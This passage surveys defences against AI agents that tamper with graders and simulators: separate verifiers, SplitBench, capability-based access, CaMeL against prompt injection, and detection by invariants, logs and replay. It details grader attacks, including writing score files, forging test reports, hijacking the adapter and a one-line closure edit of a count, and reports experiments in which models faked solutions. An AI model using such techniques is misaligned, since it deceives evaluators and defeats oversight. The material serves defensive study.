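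Harbor (2026) introduced the separate verifier as an option in May 2026, and Harbor's current documentation lists it as the default. The task's developer names the files to copy, such as `/tmp/answer.json`, and Harbor copies only those into a second sandbox. The altered download utility is not copied. Neither are running processes, so a task that asks for a working web server needs a different setup. Under Harbor's instructions for converting tasks, a separate verifier can connect to supporting services that keep running after the agent's container stops. If the agent had access to one of those services, the verifier may be reading data that the agent has altered.

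Running the grader in a separate sandbox doesn't remove the risk of running the agent's code. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses a separate verifier but applies the agent's changes inside it before testing. Any file the agent added is then present when the tests run, including any that changes how the tests report results.

The score may be stored in a file. Prime Intellect, which also runs Harbor tasks, reads the score from `reward.json`, or from `reward.txt` if that file doesn't exist. It accepts the score from a valid file even if the verifier ends with an error. If the agent's code has permission to write to the score file during testing, it can try to write its own score there.

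Even a strengthened verifier in its own container can fail. In an experiment that Houlamy and colleagues cite, Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier to a separate container with a clean setup and repeatedly strengthened it, but it still reached its verdict in the place where the agent's code ran. Their strongest attacker, which could read the verifier's code, succeeded in 63 percent of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks.

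In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted user account in the verifier's container. This is an improvement, but the expected answers remain in that container, protected only by file permissions and the kernel. Each task's developer also decides whether to use the tool.

### How SplitBench grades code it cannot trust

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench on the assumption that the agent's code will take over any environment it runs in, so the expected answers and the final decision have to be somewhere else.

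Their main example is a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to extend the language's interpreter so that users can take characters from a string at regular intervals. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, for instance, should return every second character, `"ace"`. In the original benchmark, one test file contains both the expression and the expected answer, and it runs together with the agent's code. SplitBench divides the work like this:

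1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own container, where it can try out any expressions it likes.
2. After the container stops, SplitBench captures the files that the agent changed within a set of allowed folders. For ABS, it leaves out test files and previously compiled programs.
3. It copies the captured files onto a clean copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter.
4. For each case, which is one test or a group of tests that the benchmark runs together, it starts a fresh copy of that environment without network access. It sends in the expressions but not the answers.
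5. A small program called the *adapter* runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the results.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format and isn't too large.
7. A trusted program called the *Oracle*, which runs outside the container and has the answers, compares them with the results.

If the agent's code takes over the adapter in an ordinary test, it could report that everything had passed. The Oracle ignores such reports and checks only whether the returned values are correct. Given `"abcdef"[::2]`, the agent's code must return `"ace"`, along with correct results for the other 108 inputs in the ABS tests. Working those out usually means doing the task. If the original tests use random inputs, the Oracle generates them from a secret number, so an agent that has read the grading code can't prepare answers in advance.

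Running each test in a fresh environment prevents one test from affecting another. In a Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a single program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled program with one that just prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two in separate environments, so the Python version cannot change the program that the C test runs.

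The Oracle for ABS is 259 lines long, short enough for a person to check, as Anderson wanted. But it still has to read data from untrusted code. In one converted task, an Oracle reserved memory based on a number reported by the agent's code, so a huge number could have used up all the memory on the host. A reviewer found the flaw, and every Oracle now has a memory limit. The trusted part of the system also includes the rest of SplitBench, the container software and the kernel, which are much larger.

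### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues had coding agents convert the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. One agent rewrote each task, and a reviewing agent looked for ways to break the result. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The reviewing agents asked for changes to 173 of the 180 and found security problems in 67.

Fourteen of the 22 remaining tasks needed something that SplitBench, by design, can't grade, such as a running server, special privileges or a speed target. Speed is a problem because the agent's code controls the environment where the timing would happen.

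Two models attempted the converted tasks, and the original graders and SplitBench scored the same files to check that their verdicts matched. They agreed in 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons. In twelve of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the tests or added ones that didn't compile, and the original graders ran whatever tests they found while SplitBench used the official ones. In five more, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. The comparison omits five tasks whose results didn't survive copying and seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly refused because of two faulty conversions.

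DeepSWE often runs many regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench also makes a compromise by accepting the ordinary test runner's report on these tests. An agent could forge that report to hide that it had broken an old feature, but it would still need correct values for the new one.

### Attacks on the converted tasks

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading, such as a program that rewrites test results. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how easily those graders can be fooled. SplitBench accepted none, but that result is weaker evidence, because the researchers only admitted a conversion to the study if it rejected all its prepared attacks.

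A second experiment was a better test of SplitBench. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each converted task without solving it. In one attempt it had a description of SplitBench's design, and in another it also had the task's grading code, but it never had the hidden answers.

| | Design only | Design and grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
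| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with publicly available answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the feature | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attacks exploited tests that would have accepted the same wrong answers in the original benchmark. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the correct number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote every number below ten million. In another, the agent has to translate an old COBOL program into Python, but the attacker wrote a Python program that compiled and ran the COBOL.

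SplitBench keeps the original tests, so it keeps their weaknesses. When the researchers gave the 47 successful attacks of this kind to the original graders, 40 also passed there. The other seven failed for unrelated reasons, such as a missing server. The solution is to write better tests, for example by requiring the token file to contain only one number.

The three faked features show a limit of hiding the answers. One task was to make a software library reject header values that contain line breaks. The attacker left the library unrepaired, and its code instead took over the adapter and reported a rejection whenever an input contained a line break. An agent has little to work out when a test has only two possible results, so checking values protects such a task less than it protects the ABS one.

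In a simpler conversion mistake, an Oracle's code for a chess task had the correct answer in a comment, and the attacker read it.

The researchers told the attacker not to escape its container or attack the network controls, so the experiment didn't test those parts of SplitBench. The model's own safeguards also stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The attacker had only one try per task at each level of knowledge, so a more persistent attacker might find more weaknesses.

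### When separation is too slow

Separation adds very little time to a language-model agent's run. In Houlamy and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took a median of 157 seconds per attempt under SplitBench and 152 in the original setup, while GPT 6.1 Sol took 280 and 279. Delivering each command takes a few milliseconds longer, which is small compared with the seconds a model can take to write it.

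Robot training is different because the policy is small and the number of steps is very large. Suppose a graphics chip simulates 4,096 copies of the four-legged ANYmal D and advances them all one step in 2 milliseconds, or about 2 million robot steps per second. If the policy runs on another computer with a 10-gigabit connection, sending 45 numbers for each robot takes about 0.6 milliseconds, and returning 12 joint targets for each takes about 0.2. With another 0.3 milliseconds of network delay, training slows by about a third.

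Sending camera images takes far longer. One 64-by-64-pixel colour image per robot comes to about 50 megabytes per step, which takes 40 milliseconds to send, so the simulator would spend about 95 percent of its time waiting.

Simulators such as Nvidia's Isaac Gym avoid this by keeping the physics and the policy on the same graphics chip, where each reads the other's output directly from memory. This gives up all the separation in the table of levels, but it can still be safe for a policy like ANYmal D's, which outputs only joint targets and can't address anything else in memory.

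That protection depends on the code around the policy. The simulator should limit each action to a sensible range and reject values that aren't valid numbers, since a single invalid value can spread through later calculations. The policy should also receive a copy of its observations, because if it works on the simulator's own array, code that rescales the observations may also rescale the robot's position. This would be a direct write caused by a programming mistake, without any action by the agent.

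Sharing a chip is unsafe when the agent writes code that runs in the simulator's process. For example, a language model asked to improve a robot's training program could change the reward or the robot's position in memory. Developers can still let training run at full speed if they ignore the scores from that process, take only the finished policy, and test it in a clean simulator on another machine. The saved policy should contain only numbers, because some common Python file formats can run code when opened. The final test needs far fewer steps than training, so running it separately adds little to the total time.

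## Capability-based access: giving the agent only the operations it needs

Capabilities can limit what the agent can ask the simulator to do, whereas moving the simulator to another computer does not. A *capability* is a reference that programs cannot forge. It identifies an object and permits particular operations on it. In a world built from capabilities, a program can call `reset` only if another program has given it a reference that permits that operation.

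### Lists of users and lists of references

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to the history *Early Capability Architectures*. They were designing a system for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had its own list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and gave the permitted uses, such as reading but not writing. A program referred to an object by its position in the list, so it couldn't refer to anything that wasn't on the list. It could also start another program with a shorter list, which was useful for testing code that might be faulty.

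Most operating systems instead attach an *access control list* to each object, which records what each user may do with it. For the warehouse, the same table can describe both arrangements:

| | Push | Look | Reset | Set state | Read final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harness | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grader | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An access control list stores one column of this table, and a capability list stores one row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two behave differently once programs start running, so they are not equivalent. With access control lists, any program can name any file, and the system then checks which user is running the program, so the name and the permission come from different places. With capabilities, a program that can refer to an object also has permission to use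 it.

Access control lists and capabilities also differ in how finely they divide permissions. Access control lists usually name users, because administrators can keep track of them, so every program a user runs has the same permissions. A capability system can give each running program its own permissions. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

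Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for power that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. A Unix program opens a file by supplying only the file's name, and the user's account determines whether the request succeeds. An agent's command line works the same way. If the agent's account can write to the file that holds the delivery count, so can every command the agent runs.

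### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

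Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and couldn't specify which to use for each file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped some legitimate requests. The company added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

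With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another reference for the debugging output. A user without a reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

A warehouse simulator can make the same mistake even when it runs under a separate user account. Suppose it lets the agent save notes and choose the file name. The operating system stops the agent from writing to the count file but allows the simulator to. The agent asks the simulator to save the note "40" under the count file's name, and the simulator overwrites its own record. If the agent had to supply a reference to an open file instead of a name, it couldn't make this request.

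### The warehouse as a set of references

The pseudocode below resembles Python but assumes a language that keeps a function's variables private. It stores the world state in a variable that only five functions can access, and leaves out the door key to save space.

```
def make_warehouse():
    state = starting_state()

    def push(direction):
        require direction in [north, south, east, west]
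        state = transition(state, direction)
    def look():          return camera_picture(state)
    def reset():         state = starting_state()
    def set_state(new):  state = full_copy(new)
    def snapshot():      return frozen_copy(state)

    return push, look, reset, set_state, snapshot

push, look, reset, set_state, snapshot = make_warehouse()
start_harness(reset, set_state)
start_agent(push, look)
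wait_for_end_of_episode()
start_grader(snapshot())
```

The agent receives `push` and `look`, and the harness receives `reset` and `set_state`. The grader receives a frozen copy of the final state. The copy has to be complete. If it shared its list of crates with the live state, a program with access to the copy might be able to move a crate in the live state. The developer has to trust the last five lines because they briefly hold every reference, but they are easy to check.

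Suppose the agent can write code and tries to change the count to 40:

1. It writes `state.count = 40`. The variable `state` exists only inside `make_warehouse`, so the agent's program stops with an error.
2. It calls `set_state`. The agent can type the name, but nobody gave it the reference, so the name has no meaning in its program.
3. It calls `push("east, count = 40")`. The function accepts only the four directions and refuses.
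4. It edits the picture that `look` returned. The picture is a copy, so the warehouse stays the same.
5. It looks for a file that contains the count. Its program has no reference to any file or directory.

The count is still zero. The agent can raise it only by calling `push` until a crate enters the bay.

### Narrowing, limiting and revoking access

A program that holds a reference can create a weaker one by wrapping it in another function. A function that takes no input and always calls `push(east)` would let an agent push in only one direction. Another wrapper can limit the number of uses and allow the lender to end access early:

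```
def lend(operation, uses):
    def forward(argument):
        require operation exists and uses > 0
        uses = uses - 1
        return operation(argument)
    def revoke():
        operation = nothing
    return forward, revoke

agent_push, stop_pushing = lend(push, 500)
```

The agent now gets `agent_push` instead of `push`, and can use it up to 500 times. The harness keeps `stop_pushing` and calls it when the episode ends, so any program the agent left running in the background can no longer move anything.

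*AGENTCAP* (2026) applies similar limits to the tool calls of language-model agents. It issues signed capabilities restricted by action, resource, intent, lifetime and budget, and a gateway checks them before forwarding a call to the tool.

A lender can end an agent's access through a capability, even though nobody can take the reference away from the program that holds it. Miller and colleagues make this point in reply to the long-standing objection that capabilities can't be revoked. Their solution is a forwarder like `lend`, a method that Redell described in 1974. After revocation the agent still has `agent_push`, but calling it does nothing. If the agent had passed the reference to a second agent, that agent's access ends too. The developer has to set up the forwarder before giving the agent access, because it can't be put in front of the original `push` once the agent has it.

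Another objection is that capabilities can't be confined, because any program that holds one could pass it on. Miller and colleagues reply that a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a reference to. If no chain of references connects two groups of programs, no capability can travel from one group to the other.

In 1984, Boebert described an attack that seemed to disprove this. One program stores its write capability in a shared block of memory, and a program with access to secrets reads the capability and uses it to leak them. Miller and colleagues point out that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data, which most capability systems prevent. The attack remains a danger where a capability is just a secret number that anyone can copy, like a password. *AGENTCAP* therefore ties each signed capability to one agent and session.

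### What the platform has to guarantee

The warehouse code protects the count only if the programming language and operating system provide three guarantees:

- **Memory safety.** A program can't turn a number into a reference or write past the end of a list. If it could, it might overwrite the count directly in memory.
- **No ambient authority.** Loading a standard library or knowing a file's name doesn't give a program access to anything.
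- **No inspection of other objects.** A program that holds `push` can call it but can't look inside it to find `state`.

Ordinary Python provides none of these against hostile code. Its `ctypes` library can write to arbitrary addresses in the program's memory. The line `import os` gives any code the file access of the user's account. Python also lets a program inspect functions, including the private variables they use. In a Python version of the warehouse, an agent with only `push` could therefore change the count in one line:

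```
push.__closure__[0].cell_contents.count = 40
```

A stricter language can prevent this before the agent's code runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents write their actions as programs in Scala 3. The compiler records which capabilities each value can use and rejects code that breaks the rules. It also forbids features that would let a program use a capability without the compiler recording it, such as unchecked type conversions and inspecting objects at runtime.

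This lets a developer lend a capability for a short time without a forwarder. The developer can give the agent's code access to a folder inside one block of the program, and the compiler rejects any attempt to save that access for later. The developer can also require a function to use no capabilities at all. A grader that runs an agent's function could use this rule to let the function compute an answer but prevent it from writing to the score file. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance. The developer still has to trust the compiler and the library that provides the capabilities.

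### File descriptors and a private result pipe

Unix programs already use something close to capabilities. When a program opens a file or connection, the kernel gives it a *file descriptor*, a small number that identifies a position in a table the kernel keeps for that program. Each position is much like an entry in Dennis and Van Horn's lists. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain that a program can't gain access to a new object by guessing a number. It has to inherit the descriptor from the program that started it or receive it from another program. Whoever launches Hardy's compiler could therefore open the debugging file first and pass the compiler the open descriptor.

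Miller and colleagues describe file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities. One difference is that programs pass descriptors over connections protected by access control lists. A Unix program can also open files by name, so descriptors alone don't remove its ambient authority.

*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a file descriptor to protect test results. The benchmark measures how far language models get in exploiting known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent submits a JavaScript program, and the grader runs it in a special build of V8 that sets random challenges. This build reports the results through a private pipe, file descriptor 3, which it inherits when it starts. The agent's program can print anything to standard output, but the grader doesn't read the results from there. The benchmark also restricts the agent's file-writing tool to one workspace folder.

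Ordinary JavaScript has no operation for writing to the pipe. But the pipe's descriptor belongs to the whole V8 process, and the benchmark's hardest level asks the agent to run its own code inside that process. An agent that succeeded could presumably write to the pipe too, so this protection depends on the memory safety that the agent is trying to break.

### Platforms that supply the guarantees

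Several systems provide parts of what the warehouse needs, at different levels of the computer:

| System | What it provides | What remains for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened JavaScript | Freezes the language's shared built-in objects and runs untrusted code with only the objects passed to it | Trusting the JavaScript engine, and limiting time and memory |
| WebAssembly with WASI | Gives each program its own memory and only the outside functions and folders it receives | Keeping those functions narrow |
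| Capsicum | Lets a FreeBSD process give up opening files by name and keep only descriptors with limited rights | Separating code within the process, since it all shares the same descriptors |
| seL4 | A small operating-system kernel that checks every access against capabilities | Building programs and drivers for an unusual system |
| CHERI | Processor-level references with fixed bounds and permissions, which software can't forge | Obtaining the hardware, adapting the code and dividing it into compartments |

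WASI is a standard interface between WebAssembly programs and the operating system. A developer could combine it with Capsicum, for example by running the agent's code in WebAssembly inside a Capsicum process that holds only one connection to the simulator.

Developers can find capabilities difficult to use. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites studies in which developers understood CHERI's capabilities in principle but struggled to write working code with them. Most agent frameworks can't run on seL4 without changes because it lacks the standard Unix interface they rely on.

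### A simulated bank behind seL4

Gymnasium, OpenEnv, Inspect and Harbor don't build their worlds from capabilities. Alhindi tested the idea by using seL4 to control access to AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page that an agent will read.

AgentDojo gives an agent a task in a simulated world, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data. Alhindi left the world and the grader unchanged on the host computer and moved only the agent into an isolated seL4 program. To call a function such as `send_money`, the agent needs a capability for that function. The kernel checks the capability, and a small trusted program then issues a signed ticket. The host accepts each ticket for only one call.

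The tests covered 249 attacks and 37 tasks without an attack, each run three times. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

| | Agent holds every function | Agent holds only what the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (%) | 48 | 7 |
| Tasks completed under attack (%) | 46 | 43 |
| Tasks completed without an attack (%) | 68 | 58 |

Both conditions gave the model the same list of functions, but in the restricted one the kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the agent had no capability for. The fall from 68 to 58 percent wasn't statistically significant, but a test of only 37 tasks could easily have missed a real loss.

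Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. The restricted capabilities stopped 73 percent of those attacks.

These results are close to a best case. Alhindi took each task's permitted functions from AgentDojo's reference solution, while a real developer often wouldn't know the task in advance and would have to permit more. The seL4 kernel is about 10,000 lines long and has machine-checked proofs for certain configurations, so it comes unusually close to Anderson's ideal of a monitor small enough to verify. But the proofs don't cover the prototype, which ran a debug version of the kernel on an emulated processor.

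### Harm through permitted operations

Every attack that succeeded against the restricted agent used only functions that the agent's task needed. About half got the agent to pay the attacker with `send_money`, which it had been given to pay a bill. The capability didn't restrict who the agent could pay.

A narrower operation can prevent some of this. An agent given only `pay_bill`, with the recipient and amount already fixed, couldn't send the money elsewhere. But somebody has to know the correct recipient in advance, which is difficult if the account number appears only in an email that an attacker might have written.

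A wrong transition rule is even harder to fix with capabilities. In the warehouse, `push` must be able to move crates and raise the count. If the collision code lets a crate through the locked door, the agent can exploit the error using a reference it is supposed to have. Revoking `push` would stop the exploit, but the agent could then no longer do its task.

Capabilities help against a takeover through a crate label if the developer also uses them inside the simulator. The label-drawing code could run in its own isolated program, with a reference only to the part of the picture it draws. A flaw in that program would still let the agent run code, but the agent's code couldn't reach the count.

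Several agents can also cause harm together that none could cause alone. Alhindi built a simulated accounts office in which five agents shared the work of paying suppliers. No agent could do all three of reading outside emails, seeing private records and taking action, but the agents could send one another text. A supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The coordinator couldn't read email itself, but the instruction reached it in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those it made the change.

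No capabilities had leaked, but the attacker's text had passed along permitted links. Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the instruction reached no agent. A check of the system's capabilities before it started had already identified the dangerous path. Such a check is possible on seL4 when the developer fixes every link in advance.

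### CaMeL and the origin of each value

To stop an agent from paying the wrong person, the system has to check the contents of a call as well as the function. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by tracking where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted data.
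2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted data, a *quarantined* language model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, and they provide the information for restricting what a program does with a value. Dennis and Van Horn used the term differently, for something that gives a program power over an object.

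Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has put a different account number in an email the agent reads for the payment details. The plan calls `send_money` as intended, but a policy can block the call because the account number came from an email. The account number for a genuine bill may also come from an email, so a strict policy would block legitimate payments too.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger cost. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and measured how many of 97 harmless tasks the teams completed:

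| Model | Tasks without CaMeL (%) | Tasks with CaMeL (%) | Tasks with multi-CaMeL (%) | Attacks without CaMeL (%) | Attacks with CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

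The remaining successful attacks against CaMeL worked because one agent's data became another agent's instructions. For example, an agent read a web page with a hidden command and included that command in a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model added the attacker's command to the plan. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, sends instructions and data separately between agents, and no attack succeeded against it.

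Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write the whole plan before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its plan, so it can't add a step when it learns something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL generally reduces task completion less for stronger models, though not consistently. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by 8 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by about 20. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the table even without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL reduced its task completion with no measured gain in security. Stronger attacks might reveal a gain, since attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

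The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so their scores measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data. Policies might stop more attacks that change a value, such as an account number, but could also block more legitimate work.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the plan runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks it against rules that cover the whole task, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the system shows the privileged model how, and the model can revise the plan. To keep the check manageable, Nikolaou and colleagues simplify loops, which can cause the system to reject some safe plans.

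CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't predict what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes plans with many branches for different situations, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. On OSWorld, the system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

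An attacker could still influence which branch the agent followed. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The plan allowed the agent to dismiss cookie notices, so the attacker only had to supply a fake one. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a click specifies only a position on the screen, and it may close a notice or delete a file. A policy for `send_money`, by contrast, can check the recipient.

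## Checking that an outcome was reached by permitted actions

Separation and capabilities limit what an agent can do, but a flaw in either may go unnoticed, so developers also need a way to check a finished episode. Checking the final state isn't enough, because a warehouse with three crates in the bay and a count of 3 looks the same whether the robot pushed the crates in or edited the file that stores their positions. Breaking some rules, such as a ban on reading a certain file, leaves no trace in the final state.

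In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such violations in τ-bench, which tests agents as customer-service staff for a simulated airline and shop and scores them mainly by the final state of a database. They used GPT-5 to compare full transcripts from three models with the company's rules. Depending on the model and the setting, 27 to 78 percent of the successes involved at least one violation. The database alone could not have revealed these violations, many of which were false statements to customers rather than forbidden actions. GPT-5 was one of the three models, so it was judging its own transcripts as well as the others.

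### Rules that every state must obey

An *invariant* is a condition that always holds if the world is working correctly. Suppose the warehouse has 12 crates, and a crate that enters the bay stays there. After each step, a program outside the agent's reach can check that:

- the crates on the floor and in the bay add up to 12, so none has appeared or vanished;
- the delivery count equals the number of crates in the bay;
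- no crate has moved further than the robot can push it in one step;
- no crate has gone through the doorway while the door was locked.

An agent that changes the count to 40 breaks the second rule. A more careful agent could move nine crates into the bay and add nine to the count, which satisfies the first two rules but breaks the third. A program that checks only the final state would not detect this, because checking the last two rules requires comparing each state with the one before.

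The door rule also catches the collision error that lets a crate through. The checking program can apply the rule that crates can't pass a locked door without calculating the collision correctly.

In a mock office, an agent may complete its task but also change files that have nothing to do with it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training tasks that check for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. Such checks are easy to run, but they catch only violations of the rules that a developer thought to write.

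### A log that reveals changes

A record of every action gives a fuller picture, provided nobody can alter it unnoticed. The usual method uses a *hash*, a short number computed from data in such a way that any change to the data almost certainly changes the number. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, links its log entries like this:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ)

Here n is the entry's position, hₙ is its hash, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 17, its stored hash no longer matches. Each hash depends on the one before, so recomputing the hash for entry 17 makes the stored hash for entry 18 wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the log can recompute the whole chain, and only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal this.

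An unaltered log can still be incomplete or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain can't reveal an event that was never logged or an entry that was false when it was written.

A log of calls to `step` has the same gap, even if it is stored on a separate machine. An agent that edits the count file doesn't call `step`, so the log lists the pushes correctly but doesn't record the edit.

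### Running the actions again

*Replay* can expose the edit, because the logged pushes don't lead to the recorded state:

1. The developer starts a clean copy of the simulator on a machine the agent has never used.
2. The copy loads the original starting state and random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices.
3. A program feeds it the logged actions in order.
4. After each step, the program compares a checksum of the new state with one saved during the episode, as machines do in lockstep games.

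If an agent uses a shell command to change a count from 3 to 40 between steps 210 and 211, a replay of only the permitted actions will produce checksums that match the original run's through step 210 and then differ. This check would have caught the chess models that rewrote the board. The replay must exclude the agent's shell commands, because running them would repeat the edit and the checksums would match.

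The agent's model, whose output is hard to reproduce, doesn't have to run again. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* describes a setting that makes runs in this training library repeatable, but the setting typically lowers speed by 10 to 30 percent and doesn't support agents that act over several turns.

| What happened | Invariants | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the count to 40 | Found | Found |
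| The agent edited crates and count consistently | Found only by comparing successive states | Found |
| A collision error let a crate through the locked door | Found, if there is a rule about the door | Not found |
| Code in a crate label took over the simulator | Found, if the result breaks a rule | Probably not found |

Replay doesn't find the collision error because the clean copy has the same faulty code and makes the same mistake. SimuGuard found physics errors by changing a physical setting for the rerun. A takeover is even harder to detect because the crate label is in the log as a permitted action, so the replay may run the code in the label again and produce the same false count. The replay machine therefore needs as much protection as the original.

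### What prevents an exact replay

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) points out that rounding alone doesn't prevent a simulation from repeating exactly. The same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors if it performs every operation in the same order.

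Graphics chips often split a sum among many processors and add the parts as they arrive, so the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, can vary between runs. *PhysLDM* (2026) describes a test in which researchers dropped a soft tennis racket five times in a simulator on one graphics chip, with inputs identical to the last byte. The racket's motion amplified tiny rounding differences until the outcomes visibly differed.

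Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, measured this in seven simulators. A steel ball rolled down a slope into 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide, and the researchers recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They ran 16 identical copies side by side, repeated the whole run ten times with fixed random seeds, and did the experiment with real cubes too. The figures are average distances between matching cubes, in centimetres:

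| Simulator | Between runs | Between copies in one run | From the real cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.78 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.97 |
| Isaac Lab | 0.00 | 4.21 | 5.40 |
| ManiSkill | 0.00 | 4.76 | 2.52 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 1.39 | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 2.15 | 4.55 | 4.23 |
| Madrona | 11.47 | 32.53 | 211.60 |

Three simulators gave different results from run to run, so an episode that used only permitted actions could still fail a replay check in any of them. Repeatability is also a poor guide to accuracy. Genesis's results were repeatable to a hundredth of a centimetre but were almost twice as far from the real result as those of ManiSkill, whose copies gave different results from one another. Madrona's cubes had too little friction and kept sliding. The tests used one scene and one graphics chip, and the results may differ on others.

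In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, a replay may have to run in the same position as the original among the copies of the simulated world. Isaac Lab's *Known Issues* explains that rounding differs in copies far from the centre of the simulated space. In the 32-bit numbers common on graphics chips, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 millimetres apart at 1 metre from the centre and 0.06 millimetres apart at 1,000 metres. A replay may also need the same hardware and software version, because Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* promises identical results for rigid bodies only under those conditions. It makes no such promise for cloth or soft bodies.

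Some simulators also keep data that isn't part of the visible state. MuJoCo's solver computes contact forces by a search that starts from the previous step's accelerations. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a developer who restores a state from the middle of an episode without those accelerations will get very slightly different forces, and in many systems the difference grows exponentially. The developer can avoid this by starting from the beginning or by saving the full set of inputs, known in MuJoCo as the integration state.

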